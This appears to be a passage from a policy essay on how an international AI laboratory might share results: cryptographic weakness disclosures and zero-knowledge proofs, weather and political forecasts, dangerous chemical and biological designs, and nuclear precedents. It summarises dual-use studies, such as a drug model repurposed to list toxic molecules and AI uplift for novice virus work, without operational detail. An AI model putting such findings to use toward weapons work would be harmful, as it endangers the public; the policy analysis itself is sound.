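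*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which Anthropic published in July, describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. HAWK was still a candidate for adoption by the US standards agency NIST, and its designers withdrew it. Publication worked as it should in HAWK's case, since a flaw is easiest to fix before anyone relies on the system.

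Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the methods behind their next findings. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and recommended newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. Both plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

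The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and spies on foreign ones, had reportedly asked both companies to go further by pausing this research and leaving any later work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this account to the New York Times. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the request when that report appeared, and the joint statement announces no pause.

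Goldwasser supports careful disclosure because she thinks defenders may need time to prepare before a dangerous discovery becomes public. But she opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories, so a pause by honest researchers wouldn't stop hostile ones from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which gives her a commercial interest in the field, but her argument is strong while many companies have similar models. It would be weaker under a treaty that allowed only one laboratory to have such an AI, because a pause there would delay, everywhere, the discoveries that people couldn't make without the AI.

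The treaty would create a different problem, because somebody would have to decide which governments to tell about a code-breaking method. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that Germany's cybersecurity agency spent the last day of November reviewing claims, made amid a wave of online rumours, that someone had broken 2048-bit RSA. An international laboratory that informed only its host country would give that country's spies a head start over every other member, but if it sent the full method to a hundred governments, some would use it.

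The laboratory could avoid part of this dilemma by sharing only the repair. To protect its hospitals and banks, a government needs to know which system to replace, with what, and by when, but not how the attack works. The NSA took roughly this approach on 2 December, when it publicly urged faster upgrades without describing the weaknesses. The repair can't protect encrypted messages that spies have already recorded, because they can decrypt those whenever they learn a method.

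### What an announcement gives away

Suppose a research team thinks there is a 5% chance that a faster method exists, and a 30% chance of finding it within a year if it does. The team then has a 1.5% chance of success, so it will probably work on something else. If a laboratory that everyone trusts announces that it has such a method, the team's chance rises to 30%, even though the team has learned nothing about how the method works. The team also has less reason to give up after a year without success.

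In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Craig Gidney, a quantum computing researcher at Google, gives the example of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Gidney says an announcement also draws people to a problem. He thinks that in a field as small as his, it could increase the number of people working on the problem a hundredfold.

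A laboratory that normally publishes everything can also reveal information by what it leaves out, because people will be curious about the omission. In October, after a blog post about OpenAI's results, Birch noticed that the 376 papers covered many branches of mathematics but not cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, possibly because the time a search took is a clue to how hard it was.

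But saying too little also does harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of rumours and partial warnings in which even security experts struggled to judge the danger and the price of Bitcoin plunged. The companies and the government issued coordinated statements on 5 December to calm people down. Those statements confirmed that the weaknesses exist, which is itself a hint, but the rumours had already revealed much of this.

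### Proving that a secret method works

A laboratory that withholds a code-breaking method may still have to convince people that it has one, or they won't upgrade their encryption. If the method can already factor large numbers, the laboratory could easily show this by factoring one that somebody else chose, and anyone could check the answer by multiplying the factors. If the attack needs a machine that nobody has built yet, the laboratory could use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement is true without revealing why. Goldwasser helped to invent this technique in the 1980s.

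Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and your colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. Your friend hides them, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you would have to guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend has strong evidence that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

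Software researchers saw a use for zero-knowledge proofs long before the AI discoveries. In *Cheesecloth*, Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023) describe the dilemma of an analyst who finds a flaw in important software. Telling the public may harm users, while telling only the manufacturer lets it ignore the problem. With a zero-knowledge proof, the analyst can show that the flaw is real without revealing how to exploit it.

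Google's quantum researchers used one to disclose a new attack in March 2026. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) described a much more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the encryption behind Bitcoin and many other systems. They estimated that it would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, almost 20 times fewer than an earlier estimate. No such computer existed yet. They published the qubit estimate to encourage people to upgrade sooner, but kept the method secret.

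Babbush and colleagues wrote a public program that takes a secret design for the step of the attack that needs the most computation, measures the design's size and tests it on about 9,000 inputs. The design itself determines the inputs, so its creators can't pick easy ones. A design that failed on 1% of inputs would have less than one chance in 10³⁹ of passing. The zero-knowledge proof certifies that this program ran on some design and accepted it. It doesn't certify the estimates of how large a quantum computer the whole attack would need, which rest on ordinary engineering arguments. The proof also reveals two general features of the approach, though earlier work had already shared them.

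The security company Trail of Bits soon showed that the checking program had bugs. Its *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a forged proof that passed the check and seemed to improve on Google's result by every measure, with a count of zero for the most resource-intensive kind of operation. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still held. Like Lean, zero-knowledge proofs guarantee only that a particular test passed, and people still have to judge whether the test is right.

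The secret lasted two months. On 1 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, released *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), which described circuits as efficient as Google's. By September, *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) was reporting even more efficient circuits that AI agents had found in an open challenge. Gidney, one of the Google team, congratulated Schrottenloher and concluded that publishing openly would have been better. He thought the proofs had drawn attention to the problem and brought negligible benefits. If the necessary quantum computers had existed, criminals could also have learned from the proofs whom to threaten for the method.

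Gidney is perhaps too hard on the experiment. His team knew that its earlier papers already contained the key ideas, so we can infer little from the two months about how long a better-kept secret would last. The experiment also served its purpose, which was to give defenders a resource estimate they could check. Open publication makes sense when one outsider can rebuild the method from published papers. It makes less sense for a method that only the laboratory's own AI could have found, although the laboratory would have trouble knowing which methods those were.

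## Weather and event forecasts

Unlike a mathematical proof, which stays useful indefinitely, a forecast of Tuesday's rain is no use by Wednesday. A state that relied on an international laboratory for forecasts would need new ones every day, so it would soon have no usable forecasts if the laboratory stopped sending them.

Anyone can check a forecast by waiting, which is an advantage over most other outputs. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 80% scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, while one who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

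Such scores mean little until there are many forecasts. If the laboratory puts the chance of a coup at 10% and the coup happens, the laboratory may have been wrong or just unlucky. It could also forecast a thousand ordinary questions very well and then lie about the one that mattered most to its host country, and its average score would hardly change.

### The European weather centre

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) may be the closest thing we have to an international laboratory that runs the models and shares the results. European governments founded it in 1975 because forecasting more than a few days ahead took bigger computers and more scientists than most of them could afford alone. Thirty-five countries, most of them European, now back the centre (Withers, 2025, *Forecaster opens access to real-time data in boost for extreme weather warnings*). Full members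 pay in proportion to national income and vote on the budget, while co-operating states pay less and have no vote. The European Union pays for some additional services, such as climate monitoring.

The centre collects 800 million observations a day from satellites, aircraft, buoys, balloons and ground stations. It fills the large gaps between them with its previous forecast to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment. A physics-based model then calculates how the atmosphere will change, in steps of a few minutes, up to 15 days ahead. Small errors in the estimate grow quickly, so the centre repeats the calculation from slightly different starting points. If it rains over Lisbon in 20 of 50 runs, the chance of rain there is about 40%.

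In February 2025 ECMWF began running an AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physics-based model. AIFS learned from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over six hours, and it forecasts further ahead by repeating that step. ECMWF (2025) reports that AIFS outperforms leading physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. A version that makes 51 slightly different forecasts followed in July, although on a coarser grid. ECMWF notes that the AI still needs the physics-based estimate of the current atmosphere as its starting point.

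The member states did not have to give up their national weather models to join ECMWF. Britain, France and Germany still run their own, as do the United States, China and Japan. ECMWF's first fifty years are good evidence that states will share the cost of a laboratory whose products they want, but not that they would close their national programmes to get them.

### What ECMWF gives away

For most of its history, ECMWF charged companies and many other outsiders for its real-time data. It began to relax this policy in 2018. According to ECMWF's *Open Data Roadmap*, the whole real-time catalogue has been under a CC BY 4.0 licence since 1 October 2025, with no fee for the data themselves. That was a year earlier than ECMWF had planned.

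Some users still pay to get forecasts sooner. Insurance Journal's *AI Drives Weather Data Demand Surge for Europe's Top Forecaster* (2025) reported that the centre would release free higher-resolution data with a two-hour delay. An electricity trader will pay to see a forecast before competitors do, though the same delay wouldn't matter to a biologist waiting for a protein structure.

The members now pay for forecasts that everyone else can get for free. They presumably keep paying because the forecasts would stop if they all left, and because they get votes and time on the supercomputer. A laboratory that wanted to reserve its products for members would find forecasts easier to restrict than databases, because a leaked copy of the AlphaFold database would be useful for years, while somebody would have to leak a new forecast every day.

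ECMWF also shares training courses, software and the AIFS model itself. Its most influential contribution may be ERA5, an hourly reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. Google DeepMind, Huawei and Nvidia all trained AI weather models on it, and by 2023 some of these rivalled ECMWF's own physics-based model. The companies had used published results to build a forecasting capability, much as data from the Protein Data Bank had helped to create AlphaFold.

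But a weather model is of little use without an estimate of today's atmosphere, and most of these models take theirs from ECMWF or another large centre. A state can therefore have a model's weights and still depend on a centre for new data every day. The centre also depends on its users, because national weather services around the world provide many of the observations. A state in a dispute with ECMWF could withhold its own measurements, which gives it a little leverage. An AI laboratory with enough chips and data would not need anything comparable from its members.

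### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Rice and other crops across much of India depend on the summer monsoon. If a farmer sows after the first showers and a long dry spell follows, the seedlings die and the farmer has to buy more seed. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent farmers text messages with AI forecasts of when continuous rain would begin in their area.

The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* describes how the university's researchers and Indian institutes tested forecasting models for the ministry. The best results came from a blend of historical rainfall records, ECMWF's AIFS and NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines physics with machine learning. India does not belong to ECMWF, so it benefited from the centre's openness as an outsider.

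In tests on past years that were not in their training data, the models could predict the start of a region's rains weeks ahead. The 2025 season was a harder test because the monsoon stopped advancing for several weeks after it arrived. The University of Chicago says the forecasts identified this pause and gave up to a month's notice of the rains, which is an impressive result but covers only one season.

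The government's Press Information Bureau says the forecasts reached 38.8 million farmers in 13 states, and that 31–52% of those surveyed changed when they sowed or how they prepared their land. Those percentages probably don't hold for everyone who got a message, since the survey was done by telephone in only two states. If they did, 12 to 20 million farmers would have changed their plans. The survey also had no comparison group, and some farmers would have changed their plans anyway from watching the weather themselves.

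There is less evidence on how much money forecasts save. Kulkarni (2026), in *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana*, cites a World Bank report that AI forecasts saved small farmers in Telangana up to $560. That is a large sum for a small farm, but it is the best case rather than the average.

India has since started to make such forecasts itself. After the pilot, the government planned a national system for 2026, built by its own weather and space agencies, according to Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing*. Mukherjee's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026) reports that the India Meteorological Department launched an AI monsoon model that May. India had the scientists to do this, so it had little reason to rely on forecasts from Chicago for long. Poorer countries may have to, and *India’s AI monsoon predictions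 ‘inspire investment’* (2025) describes plans to extend the work to 30 countries, starting with tests of models over East and West Africa.

The 2026 season went less well. On 15 May the department forecast that the monsoon would reach Kerala, in the far south, by 26 May, five days earlier than usual. Sangomla (2026), in *Monsoon 2026 has arrived, but India's rain season begins under El Niño*, reports that it came late, so the forecast was out by more than five days. The department may not have used the new AI model for this forecast. Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*, also blame weak local advice and limited irrigation for farmers' difficulties that summer. A farmer without water can't keep a crop alive until the rain arrives, even with an accurate forecast.

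### What a forecast is worth

Suppose the rains fail early in the season in 30% of years, and a farmer who planted at the usual time then loses 100. Planting later prevents this loss but costs 20 in any year, because the crop has less time to grow. The farmer can plant at the same time every year or decide each year using a forecast.

| What the farmer does | Average cost per year |
|---|---|
| Never delays | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
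| Always delays | 20 |
| Delays only in bad years, with a perfect forecast | 0.3 × 20 = 6 |

The best fixed policy is to always delay, which costs 20 a year. A perfect forecast reduces that cost to 6, so the forecast is worth 14 a year.

Real forecasts are sometimes wrong. If one correctly predicts 80% of the bad years but also gives a false alarm in 10% of the good ones, the farmer pays 4.8 for justified delays, 1.4 for needless delays and 6 for the bad years that the forecast misses. The total is 12.2, which makes the forecast worth 7.8, only a little more than half the value of a perfect one.

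A forecast can also become more accurate without becoming more useful. The farmer should delay whenever the chance of a bad year is above 20%, because a delay costs 20 and failing to delay in a bad year costs 100. If a forecast correctly gives a 25% chance in half the years and 35% in the other half, its average Brier score is 0.2075, slightly better than the 0.21 the farmer would get by assuming 30% every year. But both chances are above 20%, so the farmer still delays every year, as he would if he assumed 30%. If a laboratory advertised only its scores, prospective members would not learn how many decisions the forecasts would change, which is what they most need to know.

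If the laboratory stopped supplying the forecast, the farmer would go back to delaying every year and lose 14 a year. The loss could grow with time, because people who trust a forecast tend to make plans that depend on it. A farmer might switch to a more profitable crop for which both the cost of delay and the loss in a bad year are twice as large. The perfect forecast would then be worth 28 a year, and the laboratory could threaten the farmer with a loss of that size by withholding it. Satellite navigation, which is also free to its users, creates a similar dependence.

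### AI forecasts of political and economic events

Until recently, the best forecasters of elections, wars and interest rates were people. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that most experts did little better than chance, but that a small group of "superforecasters" did much better. AI systems have now roughly caught up with the superforecasters. Most of these systems use a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude, with software that makes it search for evidence and consider the question from several angles.

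The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that Metaculus users then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning in the summer. Bots took the first two places that summer, and the winner was the first AI to win the cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). With only about fifty questions, luck can affect the rankings a lot. But de Neufville, who had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, had changed his mind by August, when bots held half of the top ten places (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

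Metaculus separately compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with 1.25 in the spring and 20 a year before that. The summer gap is too small to show that the professionals were better, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time if the teams were equally good. People still took the top four individual places. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of the ten best, trailing the professionals by about 12 points.

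ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, supports the same conclusion. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI and 62.8 for ordinary people. A perfect score is 100, and answering 50% to every question earns 50. By Harford's description of the scale, 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097 and 62.8 to about 0.138. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

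Good Judgment, a company that sells human superforecasts, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* argues that AI systems follow market prices too closely and overreact to news, and says they haven't matched superforecasters in the company's own small sample of client work. It also cites large leads by professional forecasters on Metaculus, but the spring and summer results have made that evidence out of date.

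These forecasts are cheap and quick. Alexander paid $8 to ask one AI system whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040, and it answered in five minutes. A team of people would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks. The system gave a 7% chance, a second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

Governments often need conditional forecasts. A finance minister, for example, wants to know what will happen to unemployment if the government raises interest rates, and whether the rise would be the cause. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts at the institute believe AI has improved but is still behind the best people. Forecasters have been least reliable about how fast AI will advance,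 which a state deciding whether to give up its AI programme would particularly want to know. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, which Alexander cites as an example of how they underestimate its progress.

Event forecasts would be a better reward than weather forecasts in one respect. AI weather models are narrow, so every state could still build its own under a treaty like MAGIC. But event forecasters run on general-purpose models, and only the laboratory could train better ones under the treaty.

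### Sharing event forecasts equally

Forecasts are free to copy, and some AI forecasts are already public. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, lists three AI companies' predictions and reasoning beside those of experts and the Metaculus community. An international laboratory could likewise publish predictions and reasoning about famines, epidemics and refugee movements, which most governments have a common interest in knowing about early.

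Shared forecasts might prevent some wars. The political scientist James Fearon argued that states sometimes fight because they disagree about who would win and each has a reason to bluff. If both sides trusted the same forecast of the outcome, they would have less to disagree about and might settle. But a state that had the forecast to itself might attack when its chances were best.

Releasing the laboratory's forecasts to everyone at the same moment would also prevent anyone from making large private profits from them, but market prices would reflect better information. Alexander met a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. The founder did not expect to repeat this, partly because his AI had already made the easiest profits and partly because others now had similar systems.

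Unlike the weather, people react to forecasts, so publishing a forecast of what they will do can make it wrong. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast frightens enough depositors to add 0.8 points to the risk. If the laboratory publishes 10%, the risk rises to 18% and the forecast is too low. The only forecast that remains accurate after publication is 50%, because 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50, but publishing it would make the bank five times as likely to fail. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a forecast that remains accurate after publication exists in a broad class of cases.

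A coup warning can prevent the coup it predicts. If the government responds by arresting the plotters, the laboratory gets a bad Brier score for a useful forecast. Harford also quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argues that the only sure way to predict where people will be is to control where they go. A laboratory with an AI monopoly and a reputation for accuracy could move markets or elections by choosing which forecasts to publish, without falsifying any of them.

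Forecasts of a rival's decisions are harder still to share fairly, because a forecast can help one country at another's expense even when both receive it at the same time. For example, two countries in a border dispute might both receive a forecast that the first has a 90% chance of backing down if the second moves its troops. The first country learns little, because it already has a good idea of its own intentions, while the second learns that it can probably win without a fight. The first might then publicly commit to fighting, which would make the forecast wrong and the dispute more dangerous.

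Weather forecasts can give a strategic advantage in wartime. In June 1944 the Allies had observations from the Atlantic that German forecasters lacked. The Allies predicted a short break in the storms and landed in Normandy during it, when the German command thought an invasion unlikely.

A state that commissioned a private forecast would have to tell the laboratory what it was worried about or planning. A question about how quickly a neighbour could mobilise its army is valuable intelligence, and the laboratory's staff come from many countries. If states could instead ask anything they liked without review, at $8 a question, they would have nearly unrestricted use of the model.

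The laboratory could avoid much of this by publishing forecasts on an agreed list of subjects at a fixed hour, and refusing questions about what a named government will do. It would still have to withhold forecasts of some bank failures. Defence ministries would not get the forecasts they wanted most, and those with good intelligence agencies would keep making their own with whatever AI the treaty still allowed.

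## Chemical and biological designs that are dangerous to publish

An international laboratory that kept its model secret would still have to decide which results were safe to share. A rain forecast or the shape of a human protein would do little harm if misused, but a design for a poison or a virus could do a great deal.

### The toxic-molecule experiment of 2022

Drug designers use AI models that steer away from molecules likely to be poisonous. In 2021 the organisers of an arms-control conference in Switzerland asked a small company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, how somebody might misuse this technology. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at the company say the thought "had never previously struck us". They had their model look for toxic molecules instead, and it listed about 40,000 in under six hours. The researchers did not make any of them. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence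 could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the list included a known nerve agent and new molecules that the model rated as even more toxic.

Urbina and colleagues published the experiment as a warning and left out the operational detail. They recommended that developers offer such models through an API and share code and data only on request. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the team showed how easily a model can be used for harm, but did not show that the molecules were toxic. Software that predicts toxicity makes mistakes, as does software that predicts useful drugs. Anyone who stole the list of 40,000 suggested molecules would have needed laboratory work to find out which were toxic. Such testing, which usually makes an output more valuable, would have made this list far more dangerous.

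A treaty like MAGIC would still allow the kind of narrow model the company used, so a state could repeat the experiment without the international laboratory. The laboratory's own model might produce a shorter list with fewer mistakes.

Researchers have since found that some of AI's biological designs work. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes a study in which AI wrote complete genetic instructions for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses functioned when the researchers built them. The study doesn't show that AI could design a virus that spreads among people.

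### How much a design adds

Suppose a group that wants to harm people with a new chemical has a 10% chance of finding a working design, then a 5% chance of making the chemical, then a 20% chance of using it successfully. Its overall chance is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.1%. A leaked file with a finished design would raise that tenfold, to 1%. But if the group already had a 90% chance of finding an equally effective design in old textbooks, the leak would only raise its overall chance from 0.9% to 1%.

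Chemical weapons are closer to the textbook case. Armies developed very effective poisons decades ago, but they are still difficult to make and handle. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, plenty of money and a purpose-built factory. Yet the nerve agent it released on crowded trains in Tokyo in 1995 was impure, and it killed about a dozen people rather than thousands.

A new design could add more in biology, where a virus that spread more easily than any in nature would increase both an attack's chance of success and the damage it could do. In its biosecurity review of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind also asked how much the model added to what people could already get.

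Lack of skill protects much better against individuals than against governments. A state with military chemists could make most of what a file described. If the laboratory sent such a state a dangerous design, it would have to trust the state to obey the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons and to keep the file away from everyone else.

### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

Much of the skill in laboratory work, such as noticing that a dish of cells looks unhealthy, is hard to write down. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could make up for a lack of this skill. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model how scientists make a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could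 also use the leading chatbots with the safety filters off. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

Only nine people succeeded in total, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. A larger share of the group with AI reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis suggested that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any chatbot.

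AI helped much more with tasks on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. The institute also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

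The 2025 trial probably understates what AI can do now. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice, so the participants' clumsiness was only part of the problem. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

Automation may also reduce the skill that users need. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan and run experiments that users request in ordinary language. People still had to build the laboratory, supply it and deal with some equipment failures. Nobody has shown that a novice could do dangerous work there.

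A treaty would not remove this help, because nobody can recall the copies of models that developers have already published. A lack of practical skill still seems to stop most novices. But if the laboratory published a dangerous design because few people could make it, the laboratory couldn't withdraw the design when more people became able to make it.

### Releasing a dangerous result in tiers

The laboratory could also give sensitive results only to people it had vetted. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the screening software used by companies that make DNA to order often missed them. They worked with the companies to update the software before announcing anything, and published their paper in *Science* in October 2025. Most companies needed only the update, much as a government can replace a weak code without knowing how to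 break it.

The first fix took a week or two. Wittmann says in a Microsoft Research podcast that the team then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years working out what to publish and how. Some of the experts they consulted thought nobody could build defences without the details, while others thought such details should never be shared. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for others to reproduce.

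The team eventually published a fuller paper and left the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). This is an independent organisation based in Geneva, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, launched in 2024, according to NTI's *International Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative for Science*. IBBIS holds the material in three tiers, from least to most sensitive:

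- the redesigned protein sequences;
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software caught;
- the code for the whole process.

The team sorted the material by how much easier each item would make an attacker's work, given that the AI tools themselves were public. Putting the code in the top tier makes sense because someone who had it could produce more sequences, beyond the finite list of outputs.

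Researchers who apply to IBBIS give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to approve the application. Tessa Alexanian, the organisation's technical lead, says on the podcast that the requirements shouldn't be hard to meet. People without a recognised institution can explain why. If the committee refuses an application, it gives its reasons and the applicant can dispute them.

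Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. The scheme also allows material to be declassified when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. The researchers gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently.

A leaked file can't be recovered, even if its recipients promised to keep it secret. That risk may be acceptable for this material, which Alexanian says might make an attack easier without causing a surge in attacks, but not for the design of a virus that could start a pandemic, however carefully a committee chose the recipients.

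### Grading biological data

The IBBIS scheme covers the data from one paper. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading all new data on pathogens by how much they could help to train a dangerous AI model. As evidence, it cites two biological AI models whose developers left data on certain viruses out of the training. Both did worse on tasks involving those viruses.

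| Level | Data | Condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants or other complex life | Managed access |
| 2 | Data on the dangerous properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
| 3 | Similar data on viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use |
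| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than those known in nature | Screening in advance |

Level 1 would include predicted structures of viral proteins, which anyone can now download from the AlphaFold database. If the proposal is right, these structures are too freely available, although level 1 covers the least risky data it would regulate. The proposal would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when sharing data quickly can save lives.

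For levels 3 and 4, researchers would use a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they run their own programs on the data and take away only checked results. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way. This resembles output-only sharing, except that the users choose the questions and write the programs. An international laboratory could let visiting scientists examine sensitive results in such an environment without taking them home.

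Graded access might even make more data available. EBRC (2026), a consortium of biological engineers, wants the American government to build a managed-access system partly because biological data now sit in separate collections that researchers struggle to combine. But restrictions only work while outsiders can't reproduce the restricted material. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of how well AI agents can reproduce such material from limited public information.

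### Who would decide at an international laboratory

The MAGIC proposal leaves open who would check the laboratory's results before release. The laboratory's scientists would understand the results best, but they would be judging their own work. A council of member states would be more independent of the scientists, but it would probably release very little if every member had a veto.

The DNA-screening team had this problem on a small scale. James Diggans, of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, told a National Academies workshop that the most cautious reviewers of an early report tended to have the most influence, because the team removed information until everyone was satisfied. If any one reviewer can block a result, and each independently objects to 10% of harmless results, ten reviewers will block 65% of the harmless results and thirty will block 96%.

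Bloomfield and colleagues prefer an independent board of experts that neither funds the research nor is hostile to it. The board would write clear rules, decide by a deadline and let researchers appeal to someone else. They base this partly on experience at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose committees control access to people's genetic data and can take months to decide. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or meant to prevent research the agency dislikes, and that they have little or no chance to appeal.

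States would be quick to suspect favouritism when a laboratory withholds a design. Suppose an agriculture ministry commissions a pesticide, and the laboratory refuses to send the result because a slightly altered version would be very poisonous to people. If a chemical company in the host country later sells something similar, the ministry will suspect that the refusal protected the company's sales. The laboratory can't easily prove otherwise, because it would have to reveal the dangerous molecule.

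Export controls have caused similar disputes. Since 1985, the Australia Group, an informal association of mostly rich countries, has coordinated controls on exports that could help make chemical weapons. It later extended the controls to cover biological weapons. Iran and other developing countries have long complained that these controls hold back their peaceful industries.

IBBIS can explain a refusal fairly safely when the problem is the applicant's identity or purpose. An international laboratory would often refuse because the result itself was dangerous, and a full explanation might show the applicant how to make a poison. The laboratory could instead show the file to a few scientists from different countries, including one the refused state had picked from an agreed list. They would report only whether the refusal had followed the rules. This would not convince a state that distrusted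 the whole panel, but the laboratory would find it harder to invent a danger.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* recommends "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria" for deciding which users are legitimate. The laboratory could apply the same principle to states by sending each result either to every member or to none. It then couldn't favour an ally, but it would also have to withhold sensitive results from a vaccine institute that could use them safely.

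Even then, the laboratory's staff would have seen the result, and some of them would probably be citizens of the host country. For the most dangerous subjects, the members could forbid the staff to ask the model at all.

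## Nuclear products promised in place of nuclear technology

The countries that first mastered nuclear technology wanted to share its benefits without sharing the means to make bombs, much as an international AI laboratory would want to share its model's results without sharing the model. They offered other countries radioactive isotopes for hospitals, then nuclear explosions for civil engineering, then fuel for power stations. Many countries accepted the isotopes and the fuel. Some of them also built their own reactors and fuel plants, and a few built bombs.

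### Radioactive isotopes from Oak Ridge

A radioactive isotope is a form of an element whose atoms break down and give off radiation. Doctors use iodine-131 to treat an overactive thyroid gland, and biologists can use a detector to follow phosphorus-32 through a plant or animal. Before the Second World War, physicists could make only tiny amounts of such isotopes. The reactors the United States built for its bomb project could make far more, and in August 1946 the government began selling isotopes from a reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to American hospitals and laboratories. Creager puts the total at nearly 64,000 shipments by 1955, including those abroad, in *Life Atomic*, a history of the programme.

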